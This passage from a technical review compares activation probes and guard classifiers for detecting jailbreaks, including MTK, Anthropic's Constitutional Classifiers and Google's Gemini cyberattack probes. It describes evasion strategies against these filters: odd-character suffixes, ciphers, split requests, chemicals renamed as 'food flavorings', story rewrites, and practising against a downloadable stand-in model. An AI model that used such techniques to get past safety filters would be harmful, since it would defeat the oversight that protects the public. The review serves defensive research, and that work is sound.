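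AUROC can hide this because it averages over every possible threshold. Suppose that 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the other 92% score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. Something similar happened with one family of attacks that add a string of odd characters to a request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 for these attacks but caught 0.2% of them. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of them with a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them with a rate of 7.6%.

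The added characters seem to have hidden the requests from the detector. In a larger test with 850 different requests, MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.7% of the requests with the characters and 97% without them. A much simpler check, which measures how improbable a passage is, caught every attack in the original family on three of the four models, even with the 1% limit. This check performed poorly against fluently written attacks, but it caught prompts that most of the internal detectors missed.

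MTK's results also depended on its reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts that resembled a family of attacks it was missing. On Llama-3, the catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven sets fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the catch rate for the targeted family and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%.

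An operator can usually add a new signature to a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) without losing the old ones. But adding examples to MTK's reference bank can change how it classifies every prompt, so the operator would have to retest all known attacks after each update.

On Mistral, the catch rate for the same family ranged from 0% to 100% when the researchers randomly drew different references for the bank from the same sources. When they repeated the full test with 50 random settings, the settings in Zhang and colleagues' published code ranked first or second by average AUROC on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues did not conclude why, but a typical user should expect somewhat worse results.

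All these catch rates count attack prompts, whether or not the protected model would have answered them with useful help. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had classified as harmful and found that only three contained help someone could act on. A low catch rate therefore doesn't mean that all the missed attacks would have caused harm.

### Whether any model will do

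A company that rents a closed model can't read its hidden states, but it can run an open model on the same prompt and read the open model's hidden states instead. *Looking Inside* describes a system of this kind that Zenity Labs built to protect AI agents. The system sends a copy of each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, which never answers the user, and a probe reads that model's activations. This is still an input-only filter, because it receives no information from the protected model.

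The table compares Fomin's test results for this system with results for two other ways of using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It shows how often each one caught three kinds of attack. Hidden instructions are commands that an attacker places in an email, table or code that an AI agent will read. The probe's figures come from datasets left out of its training.

| Filter | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Harmless prompts flagged |
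|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97% | 29% | 27% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked for a verdict | 86% | 60% | 7% | 4.4% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 60% | 53% | 3.7% |

The probe was the weakest of the three detectors on direct requests, which Meta had trained Llama Guard to detect, but by far the best on hidden instructions. The model's verdicts depended heavily on how Fomin worded the question. In a separate test, four wordings caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, but the one that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. With the best practical wording, the model caught 46%, while the probe caught 68% with almost the same false positive rate.

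Zenity suggests that the stand-in may detect something malicious without reliably reflecting it in its verdict. In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models gave accurate verdicts while the probes failed. The two studies differ in the variety of the probes' training data and in the kinds of attack they tested, so neither shows that one method is better in general.

Using a stand-in model larger than 8 billion parameters helped little. On datasets left out of training, the AUROC was 0.83 for a model with 2 billion parameters, 0.85 for 4 billion, 0.91 for 8 billion, 0.92 for 27 billion and 0.91 for 70 billion. The models came from different families, so they differ in more than size. On one set of hidden instructions, the probe on the 2-billion-parameter model caught none, the one on the 8-billion model caught 99%, and the one on the 70-billion model caught 29% or 65%, depending on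 the layer.

These results show that a small stand-in model can recognise many attacks. They don't show that it works as well as a probe on the protected model, because Fomin didn't compare the two as filters for the same model. The labels also describe only the prompts, not whether a particular model would answer them harmfully. An 8-billion-parameter model could probably understand most of the prompts, so the tests provide little evidence about requests that only a much stronger model can decode.

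If jailbreaks left the same traces in every model, a stand-in would be a safer choice. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for such traces in eight models, including models without safety training, a Llama model whose refusals had been removed, and Mamba, which has a different architecture from most language models. For each layer of each model, they compressed the activations into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

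The classifiers worked well on all eight models, and the difference was already clear in the early layers. Models without safety training showed it too, so it can't depend entirely on a learned tendency to refuse. But most of the jailbreaks told the model to play a character or ignore its rules, and almost any system that processes text could detect that wording. The study left out jailbreaks produced by automated search, which often have less recognisable wording.

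Kadali and Papalexakis also trained a separate classifier for each model, so their results show that each model contains some usable signal, but not that a probe trained on one model works on another. Different models may have different numbers of activations, and the same activation can have a different role in each. Even fine-tuning one model disrupted many of Duan's probes.

One part of the study did reuse patterns found in Llama-3.1-8B, applying them to a version of that model whose refusals had been removed. The software skipped any layer that showed strong signs of a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless requests. The researchers counted garbled answers as stopped jailbreaks, so the result doesn't mean that the model had learned to refuse.

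### Attacks made for one model

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found across 20 open models that jailbreaks designed for one model worked more reliably on another when the two represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. A stand-in model that closely resembles the protected model may therefore share more of its weaknesses.

The operator must choose how closely the stand-in should resemble the protected model. A similar stand-in is more likely to interpret a prompt as the protected model does, but an attack that misleads one is also more likely to mislead the other. A very different stand-in may be unaffected by an attack on the protected model's particular weaknesses, but it may also fail to interpret a prompt that the protected model can. The same tradeoff applies to the small model that drafts answers in Cai and colleagues'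 method, because if it resists the jailbreak, it won't produce the harmful draft that the guard needs.

A stand-in can detect a jailbreak without falling for it. In Cai and colleagues' test, LlamaGuard 2 caught most of the prompts tuned for Llama-3-70B, but nobody had tuned them against the guard. Fomin's tests didn't include attackers who adapted to the probe, so they can't show how well a stand-in would work against attackers who knew about it.

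Secrecy matters more for a stand-in than for a probe inside a closed model. Outsiders can't examine the closed model's activations, so they can learn about the probe only by sending requests and seeing which get through. If they discover that the operator uses Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in, they can download the same model, train a similar probe and practise against it without the operator noticing. The operator could make this harder by fine-tuning the stand-in privately.

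A probe on the protected model has a clear advantage when an attack is in a cipher or language that the stand-in can't interpret. The stand-in may detect that the text is unusual without identifying the request, but the protected model has to decode the request to answer it. The probe's training data must still be varied enough for it to recognise the meaning in an unfamiliar form.

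## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from text filters to activation probes

Unlike most of the detectors described so far, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced people trying to beat them, because the company paid outsiders to attack each version. The first version, from early 2025, protected Claude, Anthropic's language model, with two guard models that worked only from text. In the January 2026 version, an activation probe on the protected model screens every exchange, and a guard model judges only those the probe flags.

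### Two guard models trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was built to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reasoned that someone without scientific training would need correct answers to many questions to make a weapon, and couldn't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. If such a person had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. The true chance would be higher, because real attackers can ask again and a trick that works at one step may well work at the next. A universal jailbreak removes the obstacle of needing many answers, because the same strategy works for most of the questions.

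The training data came from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics included high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse requests wrote questions and answers about both permitted and forbidden topics. Other software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some as jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the researchers could change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting and labeling real ones.

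The input classifier evaluated only the prompt, and the output classifier only the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read an answer while the model was still generating it.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got past the classifiers on all ten questions. Nobody found one, even when an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. One submission appeared to succeed, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The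 prototype was far too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site.

The researchers then trained a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to block help with chemical weapons. In a test with automatically generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic described this rise as not statistically significant in its February 2025 post about the system.

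The Haiku classifiers also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers instructed to judge the text but did not train for the task. This seems to conflict with Mariaccia and colleagues' conclusion that general ability matters more than specialised training. A likely explanation is that Anthropic trained and tested its classifiers in the same narrow domain. Ability still mattered. When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more jailbreaks.

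Anthropic opened this kind of system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. None of them got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four then did, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

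### Why judging each side alone left gaps

These strategies exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Some attackers split a request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text and had the model put it together, so the input classifier had no complete request to detect. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier could easily miss the danger because it never received the prompt, which explained the disguise.

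Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the later versions, tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult four-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% with one attack's formatting and 32.3% with the other's, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

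Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then the growing exchange after each new batch of tokens. It can connect a coded answer with the instructions that set up the code, much as the intrusion detector Bro could compare a web request with the server's report of how it had handled the request. The researchers didn't need to do any new training, because the existing input classifier also worked when they gave it the answer along with the prompt. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the whole system took 50% more compute to run.

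For the next round of human attacks, the researchers set eight questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system in 695,000 queries. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers found 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

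To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. Running the updated second-stage classifier on all traffic would alone have cut compute by a factor of three, so adding the first stage contributed a factor of only about two. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all the traffic.

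No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Reusing the protected model's computations

A first stage that reads text has to work out what the text means while the protected model does the same work. In their 2025 study of representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues tested how much of the model's work a filter could reuse. Their classifiers judged only prompts, and the harmful prompts asked about biological weapons. For comparison, they trained separate guard models that used 0.6% to 25% as much compute as the protected model. They scored every classifier at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, since a filter with a higher rate is of little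 practical use.

One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest guard model, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changes the average. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new research, describes how Google's researchers later encountered a severe form of the same problem. Another probe scored each token separately and kept a moving average of the scores. It performed about as well as a guard model that used somewhere between 2% and 9% of the protected model's compute, while using almost none itself.

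The researchers also copied the protected model's last layer and retrained only the copy as a classifier. By their illustrative estimate, this added about 4% to the compute, yet the classifier performed about as well as the guard model that added 25%. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The retrained layer did much worse on prompts similar to its training data than guard models that performed about the same as it did on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers suggested that it generalised better because it was built on a larger model.

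Both methods also worked as the first stage of a cascade whose second stage was a fully retrained copy of the protected model. This cut the classifier's compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than its second stage alone, even though the researchers didn't combine the scores. The first stage had cleared many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, so the two stages must make different errors.

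But nobody had attacked these probes directly. The human-written attacks in the test were designed to beat the original text classifiers, on a different Claude model. The researchers warned that probes might do worse than separate guards under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

### How the probe produces a score

The 2026 probe monitors the answer as well as the prompt. At each token it takes the activations from every layer of the protected model and joins them into one very long list. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

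s_t = w · a_t + b

where a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score s_t is a logit, a way of writing a probability that can be any positive or negative number. A score of 0 means an even chance that the exchange is harmful, 3 means about 95%, and −4 means about 2%.

Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so training uses the average of the latest 16:

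m_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token in a harmless answer scores 12 and the 15 before it each score −4. Without averaging, the system would stop the answer, but the average over all 16 tokens is −3, so the answer continues. A window of 16 tokens was about the best the researchers tried, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. In use, the system replaces this simple average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running value, so it stores only one number between tokens.

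The harder problem is how to train the probe on the opening of an exchange. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, before the rest of the answer is available. If two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one goes on to making a weapon, ordinary training would treat the lesson as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would do best by giving the lesson a 50% chance of harm, and a filter that scored ordinary chemistry lessons that high would be useless.

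The researchers therefore gave each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

u_t = exp(m_t) / (exp(m_1) + exp(m_2) + … + exp(m_T))

Here T is the number of positions, counting from the first with a full window of 16 tokens. This formula is known as a softmax, and it gives most of the weight to the highest scores. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

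loss = u_1 ℓ(y, m_1) + u_2 ℓ(y, m_2) + … + u_T ℓ(y, m_T)

where y is the exchange's label and ℓ is the standard penalty for a wrong prediction, which grows as the probe becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, equal weights would give a loss of 2.70, nearly all of it from the first two positions, and training would push up the scores for the harmless opening. With softmax weights, the opening gets almost no weight and the loss falls to 0.06. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score later. If it scores all three positions −4, the weights are equal and the loss is 4.02.

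The same weights also increase the loss from false alarms. If the exchange with scores of −4, −4 and 3 is harmless, the loss is 1.03 with equal weights and 3.04 with softmax weights. This suits a filter that stops the answer at the first alarm, because the two correct scores before it would not help the user.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, removing either averaging or weighting roughly tripled the share of attacks that succeeded. With all layers included, about 1.4% of attacks got through, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. The training method from the original output classifier, which relied on the highest score so far, also performed less well.

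A text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 scored each exchange, and those scores served as the probe's training labels. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges brought no improvement. The researchers found that recomputing the activations during training was faster than writing them all to storage and reading them back.

### The cost of a probe and of a small guard model

Cunningham and colleagues illustrated the cost with Google's open Gemma 3 models. They took the version with 27 billion parameters as the protected model, with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so for every token it performs

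2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations.

A guard model also performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 therefore performs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The configuration file for the 27-billion-parameter model, which a user posted on Hugging Face, lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. With these figures, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token, and the guard model 12,000 times as many. Using these figures makes no practical difference, because the protected model performs about 54 billion operations per token. The small guard would add 15% to that work, and the probe about 0.001%.

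### The system of January 2026

Anthropic built its new system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores the exchange throughout, and if its score passes a threshold, a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange as well. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

If the probe gives 3 and the guard −1, the final score is 1.2. If the probe gives 1 and the guard −3, the final score is −0.8. With a threshold of 0, chosen here for illustration, the system would block the first exchange and let the second continue. The probe's slightly larger weight doesn't necessarily give it more influence, because the two components may produce scores on different scales.

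In the earlier text-only cascade, the guard model could completely override the first stage. Here the final decision also uses the probe's score, so a very high probe score can outweigh a slightly low score from the guard.

The table compares the four systems, with compute measured relative to the two-classifier system. The intervals show the range of vulnerability rates that are plausible given the results.

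| System | Protected model in the attack test | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 0.038% |
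| Text-only cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is the most secure result, and the other figures explain it well. The text-only cascade's compute figure was 27.8, and the second stage accounted for about 23% of that, or 6.4. A probe adds almost no compute as a first stage, and this one sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10%. That reduces the 6.4 to about 3.5, which is the figure in the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

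The refusal rates are less impressive than the announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase measured in that early sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the two-classifier system in the table, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, the drop is about a third. The text-only cascade refused only 0.036%, about 140 fewer exchanges per million than the system with the probe, although the measurements come from different periods and the traffic may have differed.

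When harm is rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the system refuses only 0.05% of exchanges. If 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier example, the system would refuse 500, and at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the text-only cascade as the production system and the probes as an exploration of methods that use less compute. In the final paper, the probe had replaced the cascade's first stage.

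### Too few successful attacks to compare

The vulnerability rates fall steadily down the table, but they rest on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. The number of rare, independent events varies by chance according to a Poisson distribution. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists the range of true averages that fit each count. For one event, the range is 0.03 to 5.57. The system with the probe had one successful attack in 198 thousand queries, which gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.0281 per thousand queries.

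All four intervals include every rate from 0.0100 to 0.0205, so the four systems could be equally hard to break.

Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is more useful. The two-classifier system and the system with the probe had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the probe system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally hard to break, the probe system would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the text-only cascade and the probe system gives about 51%. The attack tests therefore provide almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust.

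The evidence for judging the whole exchange is somewhat better. The three systems that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the two-classifier system, which didn't, had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally hard to break, the two-classifier system would do at least this badly only about 4% of the time.

These calculations are approximate. As *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* explains, intervals of this type contain the true value slightly more than 95% of the time, so they are a little too wide. But one person may find several related attacks, which aren't independent, and this would make the intervals too narrow. A query is also an uneven measure of effort, since one attacker may think for an hour before sending one and another may send hundreds automatically.

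The systems also protected different models, and a model that refuses more by itself leaves fewer attacks for the filter to stop. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers are the main source of protection, but they didn't test all four systems on one model. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones to practise on, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice questions would have helped attackers, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from submitting partial successes that would have counted as vulnerabilities.

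Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the bounty programme for the text-only cascade had also found none, and experts then broke it. In February 2026, the British government's AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found one for its later model Claude Mythos, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted.

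### Whether the probe and the guard make different errors

A direct comparison gives better evidence about the probe, because every filter was tested on the same exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. They set each filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe ran on Claude Sonnet 4 for this test. It let fewer attacks through than the small guard from the text-only cascade and nearly matched the larger one, based on Haiku 4.5.

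Combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the small guard with the Haiku guard, which brought only a modest gain and used more compute. When the researchers ranked the attacks by each filter's scores, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku guard's than the small guard's did. A cascade that used the probe to decide when to call the Haiku guard outperformed that guard alone with about a hundredth of the compute.

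For each pair, the researchers chose the weight that stopped the most attacks in the test itself. That can make a combination look better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small, since they chose only one number per pair and simply averaging the probe's and guard's scores did almost as well.

The gain from combining the scores is stronger evidence than the lower agreement between rankings, because it shows that the probe's disagreements with the guard contained useful information. Even a useless filter that gave random scores would have low agreement with the guard. The rankings also include attacks that both filters caught by a wide margin, and differences among those don't matter.

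The choice of attacks may have favoured the probe. Anthropic's earlier campaigns had tested text classifiers, so many of the attackers were probably looking for weaknesses that such classifiers share. If so, the two guards would tend to miss the same attacks, and a probe that nobody had targeted would look unusually independent. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. But Zhang and colleagues' simulated attackers did manipulate them, using full access to open models. Users of Claude have no such access. The later attacks on the complete system also count in the probe's favour, because an attacker who could reliably keep the probe's score low would have bypassed the guard too.

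It is also unclear why the probe helps. It learned from a text classifier's scores, and its training exchanges came from the same source as the guards', so what it was taught to look for probably doesn't explain the difference. The probe may benefit from access to the model producing the answer. Or it may help because Claude Sonnet 4 is more capable than the models behind the guards, in which case a probe on any equally capable model would help as much. The researchers would have needed to test a probe on a different large model, or a guard model as capable as Sonnet 4, to separate these explanations.

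In the 2025 study, a fully retrained copy of the protected model performed slightly better than the version with one retrained layer and much better than any probe. A separate guard of that size would have been the best filter, but it would have doubled the computation needed to read each prompt. This suggests that access to the protected model's activations is valuable mainly because it gives the filter some of a large model's comprehension with almost no extra computation.

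In the comparison on about 7,000 exchanges, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, although every filter refused the same share of WildChat. Scientific questions are a small part of ordinary conversation, so a filter can meet a strict limit on overall refusals and still obstruct chemists and biologists. In the complete system, the guard model can clear some of these false alarms, but the paper gives no separate refusal rate for scientists.

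## Google's activation probes for Gemini

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are an even bigger problem in cybersecurity than in science, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built activation probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Google used their findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

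### Why the requests look alike

Someone who asks how thieves broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may be a student or may hope to repeat the attack. In a similar example Anthropic gives for its model Fable 5, scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities helps its owners fix them but can also be the first step of an attack. Both kinds of request also resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common.

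Sometimes the difference between a harmful request and a legitimate one is who is asking, which the prompt may not reveal. Google later addressed part of this problem by letting vetted security teams use a newer model without its guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). A filter still has to judge everyone else's requests.

### How a long prompt hides a short request

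Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request may be a single sentence in such a prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. The simplest probe, which scored each token and averaged the scores, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Suppose that each harmful token scores 6, each harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is

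(50 × 6 + 9,950 × (−2)) / 10,000 = −1.96,

which is almost the same as the −2 of a completely harmless prompt.

An attention probe learns to give more weight in the average to the tokens that matter. If each harmful token had 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens would have 95% of the total weight in the short prompt but 9% in the long one, so the long prompt would score −1.27. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they would have about 0.1%. The attention probe in the study missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

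Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution. The researchers' MultiMax design has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each:

score = max over t of s_1(t) + … + max over t of s_H(t),

where s_h(t) is the score that head h gives to token t, and H is the number of heads. With one head, the example prompt scores 6 however much harmless text surrounds the request.

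Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million scored high, a 1,000-token prompt would contain one about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Three probes that used only single-token maxima missed almost no long attacks, but they flagged between 8% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

As a compromise, a rolling mean averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. The 50-token harmful passage still scores 6 because it fills whole runs, but a single stray token that scores 6 among nine that score −2 gives an average of only −1.2. Google's rolling-attention probe works similarly, but it uses attention weights within each run and adds up the results from ten heads. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

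Anthropic's earlier moving-average method also detected harmful passages in long prompts, missing only 1.7% of long attacks. But it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

The researchers also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After trying about 2,500 designs, it arrived at variations on MultiMax. The best one performed about as well as the rolling-attention probe. It was trained only on short or multi-turn examples, but the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so its success with long prompts was not entirely generalisation.

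Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. Google doesn't publish Gemini's dimensions, but in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take up about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per value, and training needs many such prompts.

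### Results by type of prompt

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data. The ordinary prompts came from a different Google product. Other tests used harmless security questions, conversations that became harmful over several turns, attacks buried in code, and attacks disguised with published jailbreaks. For the hardest set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story.

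The researchers also asked three Gemini models whether each prompt was a cyberattack request. The table shows the error rate on each kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-attention probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
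| Security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Security conversations | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.8 |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
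| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.6 | 33.9 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The rolling-attention probe nearly solved the problem of length, but it missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. This may be partly because the training data contained only 41 such attacks.

The last row is a weighted average of the error rates:

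weighted error = (w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + …) / (w_1 + w_2 + …),

where e is the error rate on one set of prompts and w is its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security prompts. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This reflects how rare attacks are, but it also means that a filter can have a weighted error of 2.6% and still miss 42% of one kind of attack.

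The ranking depends on these weights. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the chosen thresholds were letting too many attacks through. With the original weights, the rolling-attention probe scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. But the plain attention probe tied with Pro, even though it missed 92% of long attacks. With the final weights, Flash and Pro score better than every probe, so the paper's statement that one probe outperformed all the language models doesn't match its main results.

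Several differences in the table are also small compared with the uncertainty. Every figure for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set apparently contained only 61 such conversations. The rolling-attention probe flagged seven of them, and Flash flagged twelve.

The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts. The error bars for probes show how much the result might change with another 100 attempts, while those for language models reflect only the limited number of test prompts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both are wide. There is strong evidence that the rolling-attention probe beats the older designs, but none of the best new designs is clearly ahead of the others.

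### Asking the model instead of probing it

When Flash judges prompts meant for Flash, a second copy of the protected model acts as the guard. The probe uses the same network, so the comparison is between two ways of getting a judgement from one model.

Flash missed about half as many rewritten attacks and multi-turn attacks as the probe did. The probe missed fewer published jailbreaks, perhaps because some jailbreaks disrupt a model's verdict as well as its refusals. It also did better on long attacks. Of the three language models, Flash Lite had the most trouble with long attacks.

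Pro is the most capable of the three models, yet on every set it missed more attacks than Flash and raised fewer false alarms. It may simply have applied a stricter definition of an attack. The models gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers couldn't adjust a threshold to compare them at equal false alarm rates. The researchers tried eight other instructions, but none reduced both kinds of error.

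The probe's clearest advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. But its false positive rate of 0.7% means about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts, so it isn't accurate enough to block requests on its own.

### Calling Flash only when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −3 and 4. A prompt that the probe scores at −6 goes through, one scored at 5 triggers the filter, and one scored at 1 goes to Flash, whose classification is final.

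To set the thresholds, the researchers first assumed that Flash judged every prompt. They calculated how the weighted error would change if the probe took over the prompts with the lowest scores, and did the same for those with the highest. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts are all harmless, but Flash would wrongly flag three of them. Letting the probe clear all 1,000 avoids 1,000 calls to Flash and three errors. The probe can take over more prompts until its own mistakes outweigh the ones it prevents.

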